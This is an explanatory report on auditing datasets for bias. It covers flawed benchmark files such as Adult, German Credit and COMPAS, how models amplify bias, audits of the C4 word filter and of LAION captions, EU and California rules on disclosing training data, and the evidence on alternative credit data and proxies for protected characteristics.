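Gebru and colleagues didn't want software to fill in the answers, because the questions are meant to make creators think about their dataset. Much of a datasheet's value comes from recording what nobody knows, as in the entry about backups. But its reliability depends on the people who fill it in, and creators who don't know that officers marked down group B will leave this out.

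The AI Act's list of technical documentation for high-risk systems also includes datasheets, which should cover where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. Under the 2026 regulation, small and medium-sized firms can supply a simplified version.

### Faults in standard research files

Researchers who develop corrections for bias have often skipped data reviews. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bias Begins with Data* that studies still commonly rely on a few datasets with known faults, including Adult, German Credit and the public COMPAS dataset.

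The **Adult** dataset comes from a 1994 American census survey, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues, in *Retiring Adult* (2021), point out that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Few people in those groups are therefore labeled as high earners, and the measured gap between groups depends heavily on a threshold that nobody chose for a real decision. A model trained on Adult missed more high earners among women than among men, a finding that Chen and colleagues used to study learning curves.

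The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans from the 1970s. Ulrike Grömping traced its history in *South German Credit Data* (2019) and found that the published list of codes was wrong in many places. One code for marital status and sex covers both women who are or have been married and single men. Researchers had used it to compare men and women, but it doesn't show a borrower's sex. Bad loans also make up 30% of the file, compared with around 5% at the bank, because the file's creators deliberately over-sampled them.

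**The public COMPAS file** overstates how many defendants reoffended within two years. To measure this, ProPublica had to leave out people it had observed for less time, but Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that it dropped them only if they had not reoffended. Suppose 100 defendants enter the data one year before the data end, and police rearrest 25 of them in that year. The file keeps the 25 and drops the other 75, so everyone left from this group counts as a reoffender. The mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it had little effect on the false-alarm rates at the centre of the public dispute.

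Ding and colleagues questioned the label's definition, Grömping went back to the original documentation, and Barenstein checked how ProPublica had selected its cases by date. A table of differences between groups would not have exposed any of the faults they found.

Simson and colleagues offer an alternative called FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with descriptions and shared software for loading them. They left out another 11 for reasons such as dubious origins or restricted access. Nearly 60% of the datasets still come from the United States. The shared software makes experiments easier to compare, but it can't make an invalid label valid. By default, it also fills missing numbers with the column's median, a shortcut that carries risks.

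They used the collection to test seven corrections for bias on 136 combinations of datasets and protected characteristics, training 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many changed the results by no more than 0.01. Every method's effect on differences in error rates varied partly with how well the other features predicted the protected characteristic. Developers therefore have little reason to expect a correction that did well on the Adult dataset to do as well on a lender's data.

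### Bias that the model adds

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker disputes the idea that bias is mainly a matter of data. She argues that this belief relieves model designers of responsibility. Nobody can repair a dataset for every characteristic that matters, because many are unknown or unrecorded. Developers' choices also influence who is affected by a model's errors. For example, shrinking an image-recognition model to run on a phone may barely change its overall accuracy but make it much less accurate on rare kinds of picture.

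The lender's file shows how a model can widen a gap. Suppose a model uses only income band and predicts the more likely decision for each applicant. Officers approved most people with higher incomes and refused most of those with lower incomes, so the model approves everyone in the upper band and refuses everyone in the lower one. It approves 62.5% of group A and 30% of group B. The gap grows from 18 to 32.5 percentage points, even though group is not one of the model's inputs.

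The model treats the groups identically within each income band, which removes the officers' 5-point gap. A reviewer who compared the groups only within income bands would conclude that the model was fairer than the officers. But the overall gap grew, because the model refuses every applicant who had a 30% or 35% chance of approval from the officers.

Training itself can also favour the majority. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the total error that training reduces into a majority part and a minority part. If the minority is small, almost any change that reduces the total also reduces the majority part, so the model learns the majority's patterns first. Their simplest example has one adjustable number, *x*, and the total error

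*x*²/2 + *δ*(*x* − *c*)²/2.

The majority's best value is 0, the minority's is *c*, and *δ* is the minority's small weight. The best compromise is *δc*/(1 + *δ*). With a weight of 0.01, a starting point of −2*c* and cautious steps, training takes about 525 steps to reach the majority's best value. It needs some 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to the compromise, and these reduce the total error by only 1%. A developer watching the total would probably stop before them. (With a single number to adjust, even the compromise barely serves the minority. A larger model can fit both groups.)

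In an image experiment where the minority made up about 3% of the data, the internal numbers of a model trained only on the majority differed by just 0.6% from those of the fully trained model. Closing that difference took 469 more passes through the data. In the Adult dataset, high-earning women were 3% of the training records, and reaching 90% accuracy for them took about five times as many passes as reaching 90% overall.

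The Adult result is weaker evidence about sex than it seems. Bachoc and colleagues defined the minority by sex and income together, so the delay may come partly from the rarity of high earners. They also measured accuracy mainly on the training records, where a model can improve by memorising cases. And the delay varied with how much a class was reduced. When they cut one class of pictures to 1% of its normal size, one of their models needed 292% more training to learn it. At 30% it needed 113% more, and at 80% there was no delay.

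Chhun and colleagues cite this research to argue that firms should consider the length of training, the size of the model and the training method when they check for fairness. Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger models, but other experiments suggest the opposite. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined how a language model linked occupations with gender. Stopping its training early would have made the model 92.5% fairer by the paper's measure, but would have reduced its accuracy on a standard test by 1.7%.

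*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) suggests why the results differ. When group membership was easier to recognise in a picture than what the model was supposed to identify, the model exaggerated the bias most at the start of training. When the group was harder to recognise, the model dampened the bias at first, but this benefit largely disappeared later. Developers therefore can't rely on a general rule about how long to train, and need to measure each group's errors at several points during training.

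Balanced data don't guarantee a balanced result. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts that some models will amplify bias even when the groups are the same size. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how training produces a model's behaviour, gives the example of an image generator that should show the same share of women in a profession as actually work in it. Matching the training pictures to that share isn't enough, and no current training method reliably achieves the target.

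### Separating the model's share of a gap

Data review is still necessary despite these findings, since a model trained on officers' prejudices can learn them however carefully someone trains it. But a reviewer should look at a trial model's decisions before blaming the data for the whole gap. Chhun and colleagues suggest a comparison with a reference, and the reviewer can use the recorded label, outside data, or a corrected version of the label as that reference.

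The blind rereading gives the lender a corrected label. If the colleagues' reversal rates hold for all refused applications, officers should have approved another 160 people in group A and 174 in group B.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected decisions | 62% | 50.7% | 11.3 points |
| Officers' recorded decisions | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Trial model's decisions | 62.5% | 30% | 32.5 points |

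The officers' mistakes account for 6.7 points of the final gap, and the model adds 14.5. The remaining 11.3 points may reflect unequal incomes, and whether the lender should act on those is a moral question. If the reviewer had used only the recorded label as her reference, she would have treated all 18 points not added by the model as a disparity that already existed in the world or the data, and missed the officers' part in it.

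Each of these gaps has a margin of error. Retraining a complex model on the same data can also change its gap, because training usually starts from random numbers. Chhun and colleagues recommend training the most critical systems several times and reporting the spread.

When a model has amplified a disparity, Chhun and colleagues advise changing its training or the decision rule. Correcting the lender's data alone wouldn't be enough. If the lender corrected the labels, and the reversals were equally common in both income bands, the approval rate among people with lower incomes would rise to about 38% in group A and 40% in group B. Both rates are below half, so the trial model would still refuse all applicants with lower incomes, and the gap would stay at 32.5 points. To narrow the gap, the lender would have to change how it turns predictions into decisions, or find features that show which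 of these applicants are likely to repay.

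## Reviewing very large datasets

The lender's reviewer could ask how the officers had made their decisions, and two colleagues could reread 800 applications. Developers of language models and image generators copy much of their data from the public web, and neither method works on that data. Nobody planned the contents of such a dataset, so the reviewer has no one to interview about them. No column gives the sex or ethnic origin of the people who wrote a page or appear in a picture. The data has no single label, because a language model typically learns to predict each word from the words before it. The developer can't say in advance who will use the model or for what, so the reviewer has no fixed target population to compare the data with.

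No one can read all of a very large dataset. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a public dataset that Google built to train language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that it contains 365 million web pages and 156 billion words and punctuation marks, or about 430 per page. If each page took two minutes to read, ten reviewers reading six hours a day, 220 days a year, would get through 396,000 pages a year and need about 920 years to finish. C4 comes from a single monthly copy of the web made by the organisation Common Crawl. OpenAI drew on 41 of these copies for GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

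### Samples, searches and sources

The simplest solution is to read a random sample. With 10,000 random pages, a team can estimate any share to within about one percentage point, whether the dataset has a million pages or a billion. But small groups get few records, as in any proportional sample. Dodge and colleagues classified only 0.07% of C4's pages as African American English, so 10,000 pages would include about seven of them. To get 400, the team would have to read about 570,000 pages. If the team found no examples of some harmful material in 10,000 pages, up to 3 pages in 10,000 could still contain it, or about 110,000 pages in C4.

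The sample also has to be random, which is difficult when a dataset consists of links. LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, lists the web addresses of more than five billion pictures with their captions. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, tried about a million of these addresses and retrieved only 46% of the pictures. Their margin of error of half a percentage point is valid only if the missing pictures resembled the retrieved ones. By Meng's formula, a correlation of just 0.05 between a picture being retrievable and showing a man would shift the measured share of men by 2.7 points.

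Search and counting tools cover every page, so they can find what a sample misses. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents software that searches for phrases and counts websites, languages, duplicates, toxic language and personal information. The software can also count how often words for a group appear near positive or negative words. Its developers ran it on a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, and used a separate cluster for searches.

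A text search tool can count exactly how often a word occurs in a dataset, but reviewers have to think of the word first. A search for "deaf" also finds pages that mention deaf people without identifying which pages deaf people wrote. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists tools that rely less on exact words, including one that finds pictures similar to a given example.

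Reviewers can also trace where data came from and what terms govern its use. For text datasets, they can do this with the Data Provenance Explorer, made by a research group called the Data Provenance Initiative. A licence can establish that a developer may use a text, but reviewers can't tell from it whether the text's authors resemble the model's future users.

Reviewers can also trace where a dataset's text came from. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 random C4 pages were hosted, and found 51.3% in the United States. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers but hosted only about 27 of the pages. Hosting is a rough proxy for where writers live, because a Nigerian website may run on a foreign server. C4's largest single source was Google's patent site, where some of the English text is machine-translated.

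### The word filter in C4

Filters are the closest thing a web dataset has to a collection plan, because its developers chose them. C4's creators removed very short pages, pages that didn't seem to be in English, and pages containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word filter, and found the filter had removed 30 million of 395 million pages. They grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. They also read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian", and judged 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" inoffensive.

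To find out whose English the filter removed, they used a statistical model of dialect that had learned from 60 million tweets.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the filter | Share of the pages that remained |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The filter removed African American English almost seven times as often as white-aligned English. But restoring the removed pages would raise the share of African American English only from 0.07% to about 0.11%, so most of the shortage must come from the web itself, Common Crawl's choice of pages or the other filters. Some of the shortage may also be a measurement error, because a dialect model trained on tweets may fail to recognise the dialect in longer, more formal text.

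Dodge and colleagues advised developers against filtering with word lists, and published the less filtered versions of C4 so that others could examine them. Two years later, *What's In My Big Data?* made similar counts possible for other large text collections. A developer can repeat the filter test with little computation by running a filter on a sample, keeping the pages it removes, and comparing removal rates between groups.

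### Hateful captions in LAION

LAION released its first large dataset, LAION-400M, in 2021, with about 400 million captioned pictures. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported pornography and degrading stereotypes in it. LAION later published larger sets, including LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion English captions.

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested some developers' argument that size makes up for poor data. It sampled 100,000 captions from each file of the two LAION datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A hate-speech detector flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% of those from the larger one. The difference is too large to be chance, but it amounts to only about five more captions in 10,000. It also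 doesn't prove that size was the cause, because LAION had relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its picture for the larger one.

The comparison shows that judging one dataset by another can be misleading. A reviewer relying on the smaller set would have expected at most 7.1 million flagged captions in the larger one, but the larger set's own sample implied at least 7.9 million.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested how models trained on the two datasets classify portrait photographs, using a list of descriptions that included "human being" and "criminal". The model trained on LAION-400M labeled 21.2% of Black women's faces "criminal", and the model trained on LAION-2B-en labeled 41.3% that way. This change is much larger than the one in the captions, so counting hateful captions is a poor way to predict how a model will behave.

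Removing harmful material from a dataset does not by itself make it more representative. LAION withdrew its largest dataset in 2023, after researchers reported harmful content, and released a cleaned version in 2024. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues audited the cleaned version and found that between 50% and 60% of faces appeared to be White, and most appeared to be male. Women were over-represented among the young and under-represented among the middle-aged and old.

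These audits used samples partly because of the work and storage needed to review a full dataset. Birhane and colleagues point out that assembling a large dataset takes less work than investigating it. Just downloading LAION-2B-en requires 6.2 terabytes of storage.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost every recognisable person in LAION-400M for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They had saved 90.7% of the dataset's pictures in 2022, before more links stopped working. A detection program first drew boxes around people. After discarding boxes too small to judge, they had about 200 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

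Girrbach and colleagues next had three AI models that can describe pictures label a sample of the boxes by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. They kept mainly the cases on which all three agreed, used them to train two smaller classifiers, and ran the classifiers on every box. About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. More than half gave no clear sign of race or ethnicity. Among the rest, White people were the largest group, about four times as large as the next, Black people.

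The labels made it possible to count who appeared with which words. Girrbach and colleagues selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. The share of men in these pictures was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of Black people was 51% higher and that of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, while the share of White people was 22% lower. With a 206% increase, a group making up 4% of people overall would make up about 12% in the crime-related pictures.

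They then tested whether such imbalances predict what models do. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", they calculated how often the accompanying pictures showed women rather than men. They compared this with gender bias in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A straight line fitted to the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias from word to word, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's.

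In the paper's summary of this result, the data predict "60–70% of gender bias". That figure is the share of the variation in the model's bias between words that a straight line accounts for, not the share of bias that balancing the data would remove. If the pictures for three words lean towards men by 10, 20 and 30 points, and the model's outputs lean by 20, 40 and 60, a straight line accounts for all of the variation even though the model has doubled every imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues also didn't retrain a model on rebalanced data, which would test cause more directly. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't White.

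### Using one model to audit another's data

The models that label pictures are usually trained on web data too, so they may share the bias a reviewer is looking for. If a classifier tends to label men with guns as Middle Eastern, it will also label many men in pictures with crime-related captions as Middle Eastern, whatever their actual ethnicity. Agreement between three models gives little protection against this error if all three learned the same association.

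Hate-speech detectors raise the same problem, since research cited by Birhane and colleagues shows that they flag tweets in African American English more often than other tweets. False alarms also matter a lot when hate speech is rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless captions, about two-thirds of the captions it flagged in LAION-400M would be harmless.

One check is to use a second model. When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did this, one model classified 57% to 61% of faces as male and the other classified more than 70% as male. Both models found more men than women, but the gap between their figures was many times larger than the half-point margin of error. The models also gave different results on whether Black women were under-represented.

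Human checks are better because they measure the errors. Suppose people check a sample and find that a classifier labels 95% of White faces as White, but also 20% of other faces. A reviewer can then correct its overall figure:

true share = (measured share − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20).

If the classifier reports that 65% of faces are White, the corrected share is 60%. The correction works only if the classifier has the same error rates in the checked sample as in the full dataset.

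Girrbach and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with those of two people on 648 pictures. In this sample, the classifier never labeled a man as a woman or a woman as a man, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the people thought the gender was unclear. On race and ethnicity, its agreement with the people was 0.638, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. This agreement doesn't establish that the classifier's labels are correct, because people can share its stereotypes and nobody asked those pictured how they describe themselves.

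High overall accuracy can also hide errors in the pictures being studied. If 1% of pictures have crime-related captions and a classifier gets half of those wrong but everything else right, it is 99.5% accurate overall but useless for studying crime. To test the finding about Middle Eastern people, a reviewer would need to have people check the pictures with crime-related captions, preferably without seeing the captions.

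### What developers disclose

Outsiders could audit C4 and LAION because their creators published them. The largest AI companies keep their training data secret, and new laws only require them to publish summaries.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to summarise their training content on an official six-page form. The form covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and how the provider handled copyright and illegal content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

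Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Microsoft had posted a similar document for its Phi-4 model but left out whole sections. When asked whether the model had learned from public data, Microsoft answered only that it follows the law on personal information.

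On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

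California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI offered to people in the state. LawAI describes its disclosure requirements as high-level, including the data's general sources and approximate size. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies had posted. OpenAI published a short document naming broad categories, such as public data and information from users. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative services. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. The law names no agency to enforce it, and penalties under the state's unfair-competition law are capped at $2,500 per violation.

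Readers can't judge from any of these summaries whether the data represent a particular group of people. A list of sources could look the same whether African American English made up 0.07% of a dataset or 10%. Shen and colleagues conclude that an auditor would need either a large random sample or the whole dataset. Neither law requires developers to publish a sample or the full dataset. A developer worried about trade secrets could give a sample to a regulator instead of publishing it.

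### Testing outputs instead

Given these obstacles, a reviewer might do better to test what a model produces. A model affects people through its outputs, and anyone who can use the model can test them. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model, because developers can, for example, give minority examples more weight in training. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite research on recognising facial expressions in which unequal group sizes had only modest effects on a model, but stereotyped associations had strong effects. Once a model has a particular use, it also has a target population again, so a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications can test it on applications from its own customers.

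But testers can only try the prompts they think of. Girrbach and colleagues generated 742,000 pictures to test two versions of Stable Diffusion, using one form of prompt and studying only gender. Zhang, Larionov and colleagues (2026) note that a bias score can also reflect the design of the test set and the tool that scores the answers. *FairLMs*, their software library for measuring bias in language models, includes 14 checks for such problems, so testing outputs doesn't remove the need to review data.

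Training data may also contain the tests later used to evaluate a model. Dodge and colleagues found almost a quarter of the reference answers to one summarisation test in C4, word for word apart from capitals and punctuation. A model trained on C4 could therefore score well on that test by reproducing memorised text. The most direct way to check for this is to search the training data, which outsiders usually can't do.

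Output tests are also less useful for deciding what to change. A model that handles African American English badly may have seen too little of it, or the problem may come from how the developer trained it. Dodge and colleagues could show that a word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English only because they compared the data before and after filtering. A developer can easily drop such a filter before training, but afterwards it may have to pay to train the model again. Testing outputs is the better use of time for an outsider who has a finished model and no access to its data, but a developer that hasn't yet trained its model should start with its filters and sources.

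## Reviewing alternative data

A lender that judges applicants by their bank transactions, college or phone often buys this information from another company and may see only a finished score, whereas anyone can download C4 and read a sample of it.

### What counts as alternative data

In 2019, US financial regulators agreed to define alternative data as "information not typically found in the consumer's credit files" at the national credit bureaus or provided by consumers when they apply for credit. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) repeats this definition.

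The definition of alternative data depends on what is usual in a country and industry. A German credit bureau may already use payments to phone companies and utilities, which would count as alternative data in the United States. Colorado's insurance rules class even an ordinary credit score as external data, because insurers didn't traditionally use it to set prices. The table shows the main types.

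| Type | Examples | Link to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow data | Deposits, balances, overdrafts | Shows whether someone has money left to repay a loan |
| Rent and utility payments | Monthly rent, electricity bills | Shows whether someone pays regular bills |
| Education and job history | College, field of study, employer | Suggests future income |
| Digital traces | Type of phone, email address, time of purchase | Often unclear |
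| Driving data (telematics) | Speed, braking, hours of driving | Shows how someone drives, for car insurance |

The Federal Reserve considers financial data the most promising for lending because it is generally accurate and lenders can explain how they use it. Overdrafts, for instance, resemble the missed payments that make up 35% of a conventional credit score. A complex model that uses non-financial data may rely on a feature that predicts repayment for no obvious reason.

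### The case for using it

About 7 million American adults have no credit history and another 25 million have too little for a conventional score, together about one adult in eight. Older estimates were much higher. FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), for example, put the number without a reliable score at 45 to 60 million.

Supporters also want to find "invisible primes", people with low scores and short credit histories who are nevertheless likely to repay. Blattner and Nelson found that scores based on thin files contain more noise, so some of these people look riskier than they are. Bank records could help identify them.

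Automation also matters for small loans. Lenders have long read bank statements by hand for mortgages, but a $500 loan repaid in three instalments at 36% interest a year earns only about $30, too little to pay for that work. If software can read the statements cheaply, a bank may be able to lend to someone whose alternative is a payday loan at nearly 400%.

### Evidence on bank accounts

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, examined six lenders that already used cash-flow data. Its funders were Flourish, a fintech venture fund, and the Milken Institute, a think tank. At the five lenders that supplied loan records, models using only cash-flow data had AUCs between 0.572 and 0.725. At one lender, adding cash-flow data to traditional data raised the AUC from 0.720 to 0.758. The sixth lender ran its own analysis, in which its cash-flow measure had an AUC of 0.532, barely better than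 chance.

These lenders served many people with low credit scores or none. But FinRegLab could study only applicants who had received loans, and its records didn't cover a recession.

Zhao and Cochran (2025) followed with a much larger study for the same organisation, *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, supported by JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They combined credit bureau files with bank records for 424,546 people who had opened a credit account in 2018 or early 2019. They trained logistic regression and machine learning models to predict serious default within 12 months. The last column shows how many people a lender using each model would approve if it accepted everyone with a predicted risk below 3%.

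| Model | AUC | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bureau data | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, bureau and cash-flow data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, bureau data | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, bureau and cash-flow data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Switching to machine learning helped much more than adding bank records. Zhao and Cochran believe that cash-flow data would have helped more if the sample had included more people with little credit history. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it because the sample included only people who already had a loan and a credit score.

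### Evidence on education and jobs

Upstart is an American online lending platform that uses applicants' education and job history. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) compared Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that the company had developed in coordination with the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Upstart supplied the data and employed Carmichael, but according to the paper, the agreement with Upstart protected the researchers' independence.

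The traditional model would have rejected about 70% of the people with credit scores below 640 whom Upstart funded. *Invisible Primes*, in its later, published version, reports that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. Both figures could be true of the same lender, because the first is a percentage of the people Upstart funded and the second is a percentage of the people traditional models reject. For example, if a traditional model rejected 800 of 1,000 low-score applicants, Upstart might approve and fund 160 of those 800, or 20%, and 70 of the other 200. The traditional model would then have rejected 160 of the 230 people Upstart funded, or about 70%.

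Di Maggio and colleagues also found that, below a credit score of 700, Upstart borrowers with higher scores were no less likely to default. This could be a result of how Upstart selects borrowers. If it funds people with low scores only when the rest of their application looks strong, scores will predict default less well among its borrowers than among all applicants. However, the researchers also had data on rejected applicants, and report that their results hold for that group too.

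Di Maggio and colleagues added the alternative features to the traditional model to separate the value of the data from that of the method. This produced about two-thirds of Upstart's improvement in AUC, and the more sophisticated model produced the rest. Zhao and Cochran found nearly the opposite, but they studied bank records and mostly people with established credit. The published version of *Invisible Primes* suggests a way to reconcile these results, because it attributes the gains for people with thin files mainly to alternative data and finds that better models add more where credit reports contain more information.

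The borrowers seem to have benefited from the loans. Upstart automatically refuses anyone whose debts exceed a set limit relative to income, or who has been bankrupt in the past 36 months. When Di Maggio and colleagues compared people just on either side of these limits, those who could get a loan were financially better off afterwards.

Other people could lose access to credit. Applicants whom the traditional model would accept but Upstart's would reject tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have been to college. Age is a protected characteristic in American credit law, so a reviewer can't judge such a model only by the people it newly approves.

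### Evidence on digital footprints

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. The shop supplied the data, and the Frankfurt Institute for Risk Management and Regulation gave a grant. The researchers tried to predict which customers would still not have paid after three reminders, using ten pieces of information that the website collected automatically, such as their device and email provider.

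These ten features predicted default with an AUC of 0.696, slightly better than the credit bureau score's 0.683. Combining the features with the bureau score raised the AUC to 0.736. Customers with their name in their email address were 30% less likely to default. The difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. The features worked equally well for the 6% of purchases made by customers without a bureau score.

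After the shop started using digital footprints, its default rate fell, but the share of customers allowed to pay later stayed about the same. Some people with low credit bureau scores and good footprints gained that option, while others with medium scores and poor footprints lost it.

An unpaid furniture bill is only weak evidence of how someone would repay a five-year loan. But Berg and colleagues found that digital footprints predicted later changes in customers' credit bureau scores, which suggests that footprints help predict more than the repayment of small online debts.

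### Why alternative data is harder to review

The records often cover only a short period, and many models using alternative data haven't been through a full business cycle, as the Federal Reserve points out. Zhao and Cochran deliberately avoided the COVID-19 pandemic, so their results apply to a stable period. Suppose that 4% of salaried staff and 4% of delivery drivers default in good years, but 6% and 12% do in a recession. A model trained on the good years would treat the two groups alike. In a recession, the drivers would then have more debts they couldn't pay, and the lender might respond by refusing drivers altogether.

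Coverage depends on how people use banks and devices. Zhao and Cochran started with 750,266 people who already had a bank account, a loan and a link to a data aggregator, a company that collects people's account records with their permission. They had to drop 12% because the bank data was poor and another 31% because the files didn't contain six months of regular use of a main account, so 43% of a fairly well-off sample had unusable bank records. People who live on cash or share a partner's account would probably be even harder to assess.

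Applicants can often choose whether to share their bank records, and those with healthy balances have more reason to agree. A lender that trains a model on volunteers' records may misjudge everyone else. If the lender treats a refusal as a bad sign, it also penalises people who simply value their privacy.

Even a bank transaction needs interpretation. A worker might earn £2,000 a month, move £500 into savings, and move it back when the bills arrive. Adding up the money entering both accounts would give an income of £3,000. Zhao and Cochran removed such transfers by looking for equal amounts that left one account and entered another within three days. But if the worker had linked only her current account, the returning £500 would have no match, and her income would appear to be £2,500. The aggregator in their study also used its own models to sort transactions into 64 categories, such as salary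 and rent. A reviewer would need to check whether those models make more mistakes for people who have several employers or are paid in cash.

The meaning of a feature can also change over time. An iPhone was a good sign of high income when Berg and colleagues collected their data in 2015 and 2016. As people sell old phones or pass them on to relatives, the operating system becomes a weaker sign of the phone owner's income. Borrowers recorded as iOS users in 2016 may therefore differ from those recorded as iOS users in 2026.

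People may also change their behaviour once they know what a lender looks at. Suppose half of a shop's customers have their name in their email address, and 0.7% of them default, compared with 1% of the others. If everyone else opened a new address with their name in it, 0.85% of customers with such an address would default, and the feature would no longer help predict who defaults. Switching to a more expensive phone is harder, so such features may stay useful for longer but favour people with money. Berg and colleagues also worry about the effect on daily life if people chose their phones and websites to please lenders.

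Finally, companies guard their methods. Di Maggio and colleagues note that financial technology firms treat their lending models as important intellectual property, so outsiders seldom get to study them. An insurer that buys a "lifestyle score" can compare the average score of two groups, but can't tell whether shopping, location or court records caused the difference. It also can't ask the people who collected the data what a blank means. Before buying, it should ask the vendor for each source, the dates covered, the share of people missing and how the score handles them. If the vendor refuses, the insurer can't soundly claim to have reviewed the data.

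### How harmless features reveal a protected characteristic

A long list of weak clues can identify someone's group almost as well as asking them. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B, and many yes-or-no features, such as "shops late at night" or "pays by prepaid phone", that are each true of 60% of group B and 40% of group A. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds that an applicant belongs to group B by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each "no" divides them by 1.5.

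A single feature reveals little about which group a person belongs to. But if the features are unrelated within each group, their effects on the odds multiply, and the best guess is group B for anyone with more "yes" than "no" answers.

| Number of features | Groups guessed correctly | AUC for guessing the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 11 | 75% | 0.83 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.92 |
| 51 | 93% | 0.98 |
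| 101 | 98% | 0.998 |

Real features overlap, so each new one adds less than it does in this table. But some are much stronger clues than a 60% to 40% split, and the Federal Reserve notes that complex models can use thousands of data points.

A credit model will in effect infer people's group if this helps it predict the label, even if it isn't instructed to. Suppose the records show that 10% of group A and 20% of group B defaulted, perhaps because of past exclusion or faulty records, and that none of the features is related to default within either group. With one feature, the model would predict a 16% risk for people who answer "yes" and 14% for people who answer "no". With 101 features, it would predict close to 20% for nearly everyone in group B and close to 10% for nearly everyone in group A, which is almost the same result as if the lender had given it each person's group.

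This is why deleting the group column, which Chhun and colleagues call "fairness-through-unawareness", achieves little. Deleting the most suspicious features may not help much either. In the example, removing five of 25 features only lowers the AUC for guessing the group from 0.92 to 0.90.

### Testing for proxies

Reviewers can measure how much a dataset reveals about a protected characteristic by training a separate model to predict it from all the other features. An AUC near 0.5 means that this model did about as well as chance, although a stronger one might do better. A high AUC means that the other features contain information about the characteristic. The lending model may not use that information, so reviewers also have to compare its scores across groups.

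A more basic limit of the test is that it measures whether a feature is associated with a protected attribute, not whether using the feature is justified. A model that predicts sex would flag both engine size and the driver's height, but the European Commission's guidance lets motor insurers use engine size and not height, because engine size is linked to accidents independently of sex.

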